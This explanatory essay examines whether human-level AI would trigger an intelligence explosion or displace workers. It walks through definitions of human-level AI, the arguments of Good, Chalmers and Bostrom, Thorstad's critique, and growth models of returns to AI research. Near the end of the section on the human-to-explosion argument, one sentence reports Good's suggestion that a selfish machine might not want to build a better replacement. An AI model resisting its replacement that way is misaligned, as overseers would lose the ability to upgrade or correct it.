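# Would human-level AI set off an intelligence explosion, or replace workers without one?

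## What human-level AI, takeoff and displacement mean

Human-level AI is AI that does a stated set of mental tasks as well as a competent person. One prediction is that such machines would take over the work of improving AI and do it so fast that they would soon far surpass people. The statistician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Another prediction is that machines will take over most paid work.

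An intelligence explosion and the replacement of workers are separate predictions, though they often appear together in public debate. An explosion would begin inside the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Replacing workers would involve every employer in the economy, and would depend on prices, laws and customs as well as on what machines can do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difference. It uses a survey of the US public and of staff at the AI company Anthropic to examine whether people disagree about AI's economic future because they expect different rates of technical progress, or because they expect the same progress to reach the economy at different speeds.

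### Three readings of "human-level"

The phrase "human-level" leaves open which human, which tasks and what price. Writers have filled the gaps in at least three ways.

On the typical-worker reading, a machine is human-level when it can do most jobs about as well as the ordinary people who hold them. The questionnaire in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, sent to AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, describes a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition doesn't take the machine's price into account.

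Under the AI-researcher reading, human-level AI needs much less breadth but much more depth, because it has to match an expert in one occupation, AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, chose this standard in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research."

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, uses the every-task reading. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, without help, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

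Suppose a company builds a system that proposes changes to AI models, writes the code, runs the experiments and judges the results as well as a strong researcher, for a tenth of the researcher's salary. The system meets the AI-researcher reading of human-level AI. But if it is worse than an ordinary teacher, buyer or claims handler at teaching a primary-school class, negotiating with a supplier for months or settling a disputed insurance claim, it fails both the typical-worker and every-task readings. Even if it learned to settle claims well, it would still fail the every-task reading if each claim cost £90 in computing, compared with £30 for a clerk's time. The company could set the system to work on AI research at once, while the teacher, buyer and claims handler carried on in their jobs as before.

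Economists have a pair of terms for this unevenness. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that help to improve AI, from broad capabilities, the skills that raise output across the economy. They expect the narrow kind to extend to other work where a computer can check the answer cheaply, such as mathematics and programming. Present systems are uneven even within AI research. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

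Some definitions combine these readings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a panel of experts as a system on commercial sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a far higher bar than matching the typical worker. But the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so it could count as AGI and still be too expensive for any employer hoping to save on wages.

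The wording of a question can also change a forecast by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2098. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could fill every occupation. The team that ran the survey cannot fully explain the gap, but they think it is partly due to the different definitions and framings. The dates also call for caution because the 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, and only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied.

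### Self-improvement, acceleration and explosion

Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that produces more capable AI, which then contributes more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues note that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

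The broad sense is more useful because it leaves the strength of the loop open. It also means that recursive self-improvement has already begun, since Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how differently observers interpret such facts. Some see the early stages of the loop that Good described, while others see something closer to the arrival of modern programming languages or the replacement of paper with spreadsheets.

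Self-sustaining acceleration would separate the two cases, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if computing power and the number of human researchers stop growing. Both have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power, or compute, used to train AI models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Rapid progress during such a build-up could come from the added chips. If progress would still speed up with the number of chips and staff held fixed, AI is driving the acceleration. The acceleration may not last forever, since the process can run into a bottleneck, an input so hard to replace that its scarcity holds back everything else.

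An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the term in a September 2026 paper, is a self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues reserved the term for a far more extreme case, in which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time".

Suppose AI sped up its own progress to ten times today's pace for one year, and the pace then fell back. Ten years of advances would have arrived in one, which is an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'. Two experts could therefore agree on every detail of that forecast and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion was coming. Chan and colleagues admit that making even their milder definition precise is "tricky", and there is no agreed unit for a year of progress.

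Under exponential growth, every doubling of capability takes the same time, so capability is finite on any date. Singular growth follows a different type of equation, in which doublings get faster and capability would reach infinity by a specific date if the equation continued to hold. For example, if the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and each later doubling half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty-four months.

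Ord shows that growth can also fall between these two. If the first doubling again takes twelve months, the second half as long, the third a third as long, and so on, the doublings keep getting shorter but their total length grows without limit. Capability then outgrows every exponential without ever reaching infinity. A double exponential, one of his examples, behaves roughly like this. Such growth could fit years of progress into months and still not meet Cunningham and colleagues' definition of an explosion. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Modellers generally assume that the equation stops matching reality before then.

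Mathematicians call the date at which such a curve turns vertical a singularity, but the popular use of the word is looser. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularized it in the 1980s and 1990s as a name for the moment when minds greater than ours make the future impossible to foresee. Others use it to mean an intelligence explosion, a takeoff, or any drastic change that technology brings to society. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. An exponential curve never turns vertical, so he must have been using the word in one of its looser senses.

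Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff takes months or less, while a slow one takes years or decades. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents how likely a machine was to surpass every human in most professions within two years of matching typical people in them, and how likely within thirty.

"Takeoff" describes how far AI capabilities rise and "explosion" describes how fast, so one can occur without the other. An explosion that compressed four years of progress into four months might still leave AI well short of superhuman ability, while steady improvement over twenty years might reach that level without an explosion. Some writers combine the two ideas. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, an explosion means that capabilities "rapidly increase to well past human performance".

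### Displacement, and why "automatable" does not mean "automated"

Displacement happens when workers lose tasks, jobs or pay because machines do the work. It comes in degrees. A translator who corrects machine drafts instead of writing her own has lost a task, and if her rate per page falls, she has also lost pay. If her agency cuts its translators from ten to three, seven people have lost their jobs.

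None of this follows from a machine's ability alone. Work is automatable when a machine could do it as well as a person at no greater cost, and automated when a machine actually does it. Cunningham and colleagues apply this distinction to AI research, where machines might match human researchers at the same cost while companies still employ people because of regulation or slow diffusion (the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use). Similarly, software might check prescriptions as accurately as a pharmacist and for less money, while the law still requires a pharmacist's signature and the pharmacy's contract for its old system has three years left. The checking would already be automatable, but it wouldn't be automated until those obstacles were gone.

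Conversely, work can be automated without being automatable in the strict sense. An employer may, for example, install a customer-service system that is cheaper than the staff it replaces but plainly worse.

Developers can limit the diffusion of AI by keeping systems for internal use. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Employers, legislators and professional bodies make other decisions about diffusion. The people at the top of these institutions are elites, meaning that they own or run large organisations, govern states, or control entry to professions.

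Readers can easily mistake forecasts of what work AI could do for forecasts of displacement. AI Impacts defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone builds or buys them. Similarly, Sacher and colleagues found that over half of Anthropic's staff, compared with 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, but that is a further belief about employers and the economy, not only about what AI could do.

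### Four combinations

Takeoff is a change in what machines can do, and displacement is a change in what happens to workers. Either can occur with or without the other, which gives four cases. In the table, "takeoff" means a fast takeoff.

| | Fast takeoff | No fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Widespread displacement** | Automated researchers carry one company's models from human level to far beyond it in six months, and the new models design cheap robots as well as software. Employers adopt both within a few years, and most people can no longer earn a living from their work. | AI reaches the standard of a competent office worker and then improves slowly, because each advance costs more than the last. Over fifteen years firms fit these ordinary systems into accounts departments and call centres, and hire fewer people each year. |
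| **Little displacement** | AI research automates itself and within months yields systems far beyond any human in mathematics, programming and chemistry. Licensing laws, customers who prefer people and work that resists machines leave most adults in their jobs. | AI systems become good assistants that still need someone to set the task and catch the mistakes, and they improve at a steady pace. Workers hand over some chores, take on others, and keep their jobs and their pay. |

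The top-right case can happen without any superhuman machine, as long as competent machines are available at an acceptable price and have time to spread. The bottom-left case can happen if the acceleration stays within narrow capabilities, or if broad capabilities arrive but institutions are slow to use them. An economy could also move between cases, for instance if a late takeoff followed years of gradual displacement. A slow takeoff belongs in the right-hand column, although after twenty years its results might look much like those on the left.

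People who expect an intelligence explosion to disrupt work still treat the two as separate. GovAI's summary of the Chan paper lists large-scale labour disruption as a possible consequence of an explosion, alongside AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks, rather than as part of its definition.

A survey of 69 economists, described in Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, made the same separation. Its "rapid" scenario for 2030 specified only what AI could do, including completing years of research in days and acting with the independence of a chief executive. The economists estimated that 59.3% of American adults would be working or looking for work in that scenario, compared with about 61.9% today.

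## The argument from human-level machines to an intelligence explosion

Good (1965) made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in only a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. Good didn't try to guess what principles they would use.

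This argument starts from a machine that already beats every human at every mental task, so it doesn't show that a machine that only equals people would set off an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, also thought the crucial step was exceeding people, and that without superhuman intelligence the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

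To get from human-level AI to an explosion takes a longer argument, with four premises:

1. Machines come to match people at designing machines.
2. A better designer can make a designer that is better still.
3. These steps continue until machines are well past human level.
4. Each step is quick.

Anyone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth should expect a slow takeoff.

### Chalmers's steps and Bostrom's ratio

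In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that AI could go from matching people to surpassing them if it were built by an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Almost every program has room for improvement, so a team that reached human level by writing software or training a learning algorithm should soon get beyond it. Reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. Making a simulation of a particular brain more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than that brain either.

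For the later steps, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10% a generation, the forty-ninth generation would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer, and Chalmers offers a hundredfold increase as one possible standard for superintelligence. But if the 10% gain halved with each generation, the machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

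The thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at one week each, but about half a century at one year each. Chalmers stipulates only that each stage of his argument, from human-level AI to superhuman AI and from there to superintelligence, happens "within decades". He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, partly because the machines would run on much faster hardware. His official conclusion is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff.

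Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the speed into a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of both men's arguments, gives it as follows:

rate of intelligence change = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once a machine does the designing, optimization power rises with the machine's intelligence. If it rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets singular growth, in which intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time, by also assuming that recalcitrance halves each time the machine's intelligence doubles.

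In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. One equation that gives these figures is dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where I is the machine's intelligence, starting at 1. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents a constant effort by human designers and the I the machine's own effort. The constant k is set so that the humans alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. Nearly all the growth comes in the last few weeks, so a small change in the assumptions can make an enormous difference to the result.

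### Why human level might be a threshold

Good's argument requires machines that are cleverer than people, but machines that are only as good as people could also speed up research. It takes decades to raise and educate a researcher, and nobody can duplicate the best one. If a program were as good as that researcher, a company could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed.

The copies might also work faster than people. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner, even if they never become more intelligent. Even at human speed, a program running all 168 hours of the week works more than four times as many hours as someone on a 40-hour week.

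Copies could also share what they learn. Good (1962) pointed out that machines could communicate closely enough to act as one, whereas human committees must rely on speech, which is slow. But a thousand copies of one researcher may all have the same idea and overlook the same mistake.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues based their version of the argument on this growth in the workforce. Chan's co-authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate their own research. The group argues that AI systems add to the effective number of researchers, and that this larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They focus on software improvements because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years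 of manufacturing and construction.

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI reached expert level. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. To allow for error, Chan and colleagues give a range from 2 million to 200 million.

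This estimate assumes that OpenAI would use all of this computing power for research and none for customers, and that expert-level systems would need no more of it to run than today's systems do. The table shows how the result changes under less favorable assumptions. The first two rows are within Chan and colleagues' range, and the last two are further variations.

| Assumptions | Tokens a day for research | Tokens per researcher-day | Equivalent researchers |
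|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| A day's research takes ten times as many tokens | 10 trillion | 5 million | 2 million |
| The same, with a tenth of the computing power used for research | 1 trillion | 5 million | 200,000 |
| The same, but a day's research takes a hundred times as many tokens as in the central estimate | 1 trillion | 50 million | 20,000 |

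Even 20,000 copies would outnumber the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ now. But progress wouldn't speed up in proportion to the workforce. Suppose a company with 5,000 researchers adds enough copies to reach 20 million, which is about twelve doublings. Progress would be about nine times as fast if each doubling made research 20% faster, but less than twice as fast if each doubling added only 5%. Running the copies would also use chips that the company might need for experiments.

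Chan and colleagues defend the possibility of large gains by arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers. A company that lost nine-tenths of its staff would have to drop good projects, while one that grew tenfold might find that its best projects already had enough people.

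The automated workforce could keep growing without new chips, since more efficient software would let the same chips run more copies. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software accounted for the whole fall, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in eight months to a little over two years. Better hardware accounts for some of the fall, so this growth would take longer. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

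### Is there a single moment of human level?

Forecasts of when the first premise would come true have a poor record. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast a singularity by 2021, though he later stopped endorsing that date. These errors concern timing, so they need not undermine an argument about what would follow from human-level AI. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that machines take over, because it happens mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

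AI systems may not reach human level on any particular date, since even within AI research they are better at some tasks than others. Chalmers has a version of the argument that allows for this by replacing general intelligence with two abilities. One is self-amplifying, meaning that the more of it a system has, the better it is at making systems with even more. Programming might be like this. The other is an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as solving scientific problems, and it has to rise along with the first. Otherwise, an explosion in programming ability would produce far better programmers that were no better at science.

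In this version, nothing special has to happen when a machine equals a person overall. Chalmers adds that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level, if it could design a better successor.

Acceleration could therefore start early, but the tasks left to people would limit it. Thorstad, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes can run faster and the rest can't. The whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Likewise, if a research project had ten stages of a month each and machines finished nine of them instantly, the project would still take a month, because people would do the last stage at their old pace.

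On this model, automating half the work can at most double the speed of research, automating 90% can make it at most ten times as fast, and automating 99% at most a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come when machines learned the last few tasks that people still did. The limits would be higher if companies could switch to projects that needed less human work.

Thorstad sees such bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that an explosion would happen at all, since one task that is hard to speed up is enough to slow the whole process. Such a task would prevent singular growth for as long as it remained a bottleneck. But a sustained tenfold speed-up would still be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, even if people still did a tenth of the original work.

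### Do better designers keep making better designers?

Chalmers considers the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in his argument, but he offers little evidence for it. His main example is the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

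Thorstad has two objections to this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that later gains will be just as large. Using it also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections are sound. Chalmers had suggested that opponents might do best to attack the thesis. In his 2012 reply to 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

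Thorstad does attack it, arguing mainly that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each catch takes longer than the last. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose eighteenfold.

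The chip figures also undermine Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as machines improve. The effort needed to keep doubling computer power rose enormously, but Bostrom based his assumption on the steady doubling and supposed that the effort had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad adds that a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make a machine twice as intelligent, so the difficulty of improving intelligence must have risen even faster than the difficulty of improving hardware.

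Thorstad argues that machines could not escape this difficulty by being better researchers, because it lies in the problems themselves, whoever is working on them. He is right about the source of the difficulty, but harder problems don't necessarily mean slower progress, because progress also depends on the number of researchers, which would be growing in an intelligence explosion.

Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the effective number of AI researchers, and that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If the next doubling in quality takes less than twice as much work as the last, it will take less time. If it takes exactly twice as much work, it will take the same time, and if it takes more, progress will slow down.

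Thorstad's chip example passes this test easily. An eighteenfold rise in effort over about 21 doublings means each doubling took only about 15% more work than the one before. If every doubling in transistor count had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up dramatically even as ideas became harder to find. But extra transistors didn't produce extra researchers. Much of the additional effort was also spending on equipment, whereas Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if the stock of computing power stayed roughly constant. The example therefore shows that progress can accelerate while ideas are getting harder to find, but not that AI research would accelerate.

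The second premise is therefore an empirical claim about the returns to research. Chan and colleagues express these returns as a number, r, which is above 1 if a fully automated research process would speed up and below 1 if it would slow down. The best estimates are above 1, but they are very uncertain. Yudkowsky similarly asks how fast growth would be if minds used each gain in ability to improve themselves further, and he describes this as an open problem.

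### How far and how fast

Even if the returns to research are high at first, they may not stay high. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had been. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Chalmers gives a good reason to doubt that intelligence would stop improving at about the human level. It would be surprising if evolution, which produced human intelligence only recently, had already come close to the highest level possible. But we can't tell how much work it would take to reach higher levels just from the fact that they exist.

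Thorstad also doubts an explosion because of physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts are strong evidence against an explosion that depends on ever-better hardware, but weaker evidence against one driven by software, which would start with the chips companies already have. Chan and colleagues accept that physical and computational limits must eventually bring r below 1, and that nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

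Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

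How much this matters depends on the scale of measurement. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. For an explosion in AI research, the relevant scale is how much useful research the machines do, and Chan and colleagues admit that they don't know how best to measure it. One improvement might let a company run twice as many copies of the same system, while another might let it run a system that can solve new problems, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

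Thorstad challenges defenders of the explosion to find a measure of AI ability that does grow exponentially. Chan and colleagues cite the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. This length has doubled about every three months since 2024. The trend partly answers the challenge, but computing power and research staff were also growing, so it doesn't show that ability would keep doubling if they stopped growing.

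All these objections rest on Thorstad's view that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He applies this to the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, through a long period of accelerating growth. He is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence for it. But the milder explosion that Chan and colleagues describe could end well short of superintelligence, so their claim needs less evidence, though it still depends on the returns to research staying high for a while.

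The time needed to train models may also undermine the fourth premise, that each step is quick. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each of the forty-nine generations in the earlier example needed a three-month run, the whole sequence would take more than twelve years, however fast the machines could think. Companies might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

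Someone could also decide to stop the process. Chalmers's conclusion assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a war that sets technology back or a decision not to build more capable machines. He thinks lack of motivation or deliberate prevention is the most likely reason an explosion wouldn't happen. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent such machines, for fear that another country would build them first. A selfish machine might also not want to design a much better one to replace it, as Good noted in 1962.

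## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies away

Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, arguing that even if AI did all the research, progress could slow because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of a company with a fixed stock of chips and one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the company's software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress dies away even though no human is slowing it down.

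Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead. These doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued forever, infinitely many would fit into eight months. AI does all the research in both cases, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work only in the second.

### The Jones model

The standard model of when self-improvement speeds up or dies away comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain economic growth. When the model is applied to AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and L is the number of researchers. The model gives dA/dt, the rate at which A rises.

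The simplest assumption is that every researcher contributes equally:

dA/dt = δL

Here δ is the output of one researcher. But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Jones allows for this by raising the number of researchers, L, to a power, λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to get twice as much done.

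Earlier discoveries also affect the difficulty of later ones, so the full equation includes A itself:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage gain halves each time A doubles. If β is above 1, the absolute gain shrinks too.

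Whenever β is above zero, a fixed team can't sustain exponential growth. Jones explained that technology had grown steadily because the number of researchers had kept growing too. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as L. Chan and colleagues call this ratio r and use it to measure returns to research. If r is 0.5, research effort has to grow by about 10% a year to keep efficiency growing by 5%.

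Automation changes the model because better software now supplies more researchers. Ord describes how recent modellers represent this: the amount of AI labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, A. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power fixed, progress speeds up if the exponent on A is above 1. This happens when λ is greater than β, which is also when r is above 1. The exponent and r are usually different numbers, though. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 0.8 and the exponent is 0.9.

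Since A measures only efficiency, this version of the model describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable as long as more efficient software leads to more research. A company that could run twice as many AI researchers, but no more experiments, might get much less than twice as much research done.

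### The two loops in the acceleration condition

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the Jones model so that it doesn't require full automation or fixed exponents. Their condition concerns the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, which is the percentage by which the yearly amount of new improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%.

Progress accelerates by itself only if a 1% rise in the software's efficiency increases the yearly improvement in efficiency by more than 1%. If the yearly improvement also rises by 1%, the software keeps improving at the same percentage rate, which is exponential growth. If the yearly improvement rises by less, the percentage rate falls.

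Two feedback loops add up to the total. In the self-feedback loop, existing discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find, whoever is looking for them. This is the 1 − β of the Jones model. In the core feedback loop, more efficient software produces more capable AI, which then contributes more to research. Its strength is the product of two elasticities, that of capability to efficiency and that of new improvements to capability. The whole condition is:

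self-feedback + (capability's response to efficiency × research's response to capability) > 1

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the yearly improvement by 0.4%. It also raises capability by 0.8%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.5%. The core loop therefore contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, bringing the total to 0.8. Because this is below 1, self-improvement dies away. If research responded more strongly to capability, at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the core loop would contribute 0.72 and the total would be 1.12. Because this is above 1, progress would speed up, even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed constant.

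The share of research that machines do is not part of this condition. Automating the last human tasks might or might not push the total above 1, and the total could pass 1 while people still had plenty to do. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the total is currently below 1 but rising.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a similar threshold, using a model in which each improvement takes time to feed back into research. It compares the process to reproduction. A small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle if the feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of research, and to a smaller one if it doesn't. The feedback can be strong with people in the loop if they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, and it can be weak in a fully autonomous system if most of the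 system's work fails evaluation.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds up research but doesn't move it across the threshold. An industry can pass the threshold even if none of its companies would do so alone. For example, a gain at either of two rival companies might lead to 0.7 times as much gain at the same company in the next cycle, plus 0.4 times as much at its competitor through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Gains would fade at either company alone, but the combined gain in each cycle is 1.1 times that of the cycle before.

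Self-improvement that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are very likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. Progress that depended on that code would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI could also improve something else.

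### Three growth paths

The three cases below show how much the total elasticity, e, matters. In each case e is constant, so with suitable units the model becomes dA/dt = A^e, where A is efficiency and time is in years. A starts at 1, so efficiency initially grows at the same rate in all three cases.

| Time | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
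| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 3 years | 6.25 | 20 | – |

For e = 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)². A never levels off, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. For e = 1, growth is exponential, with a doubling about every eight months. For e = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². Each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, and A grows without limit as t approaches two years.

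An elasticity only just above 1 gives a much slower explosion. A becomes infinite 1/(e − 1) years after the start, which is ten years if e is 1.1. During the first year, that path would be very hard to tell from one on which growth was dying away. After twelve months, A would be 2.9 if e were 1.1 and 2.6 if e were 0.9. After five years, the figures would be about 1,000 and 58.

Self-improvement that is dying away can still be fast at first. Forethought considers a case where full automation has cut the doubling time of AI software to one month and r is 0.7. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times more efficient in ten months. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency roughly every six months. At that pace, the same progress would take about two and a half years. After the ten months, progress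 would keep slowing.

### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers can estimate r before anyone automates AI research, by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. The estimates vary enormously between fields.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed more and more research to keep up a steady rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that the self-feedback loop alone is well below 1. But r could still be 1 or higher, because it also depends on what the extra researchers achieve. Thorstad's chip figures imply an r of about 5, since research effort grew much more slowly than the number of transistors.

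For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies an r of only about 0.32. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. It grew by about 1.4% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by about 5.2%. They measured effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by an estimate of researchers' wages, based on the earnings of men with at least four years of higher education.

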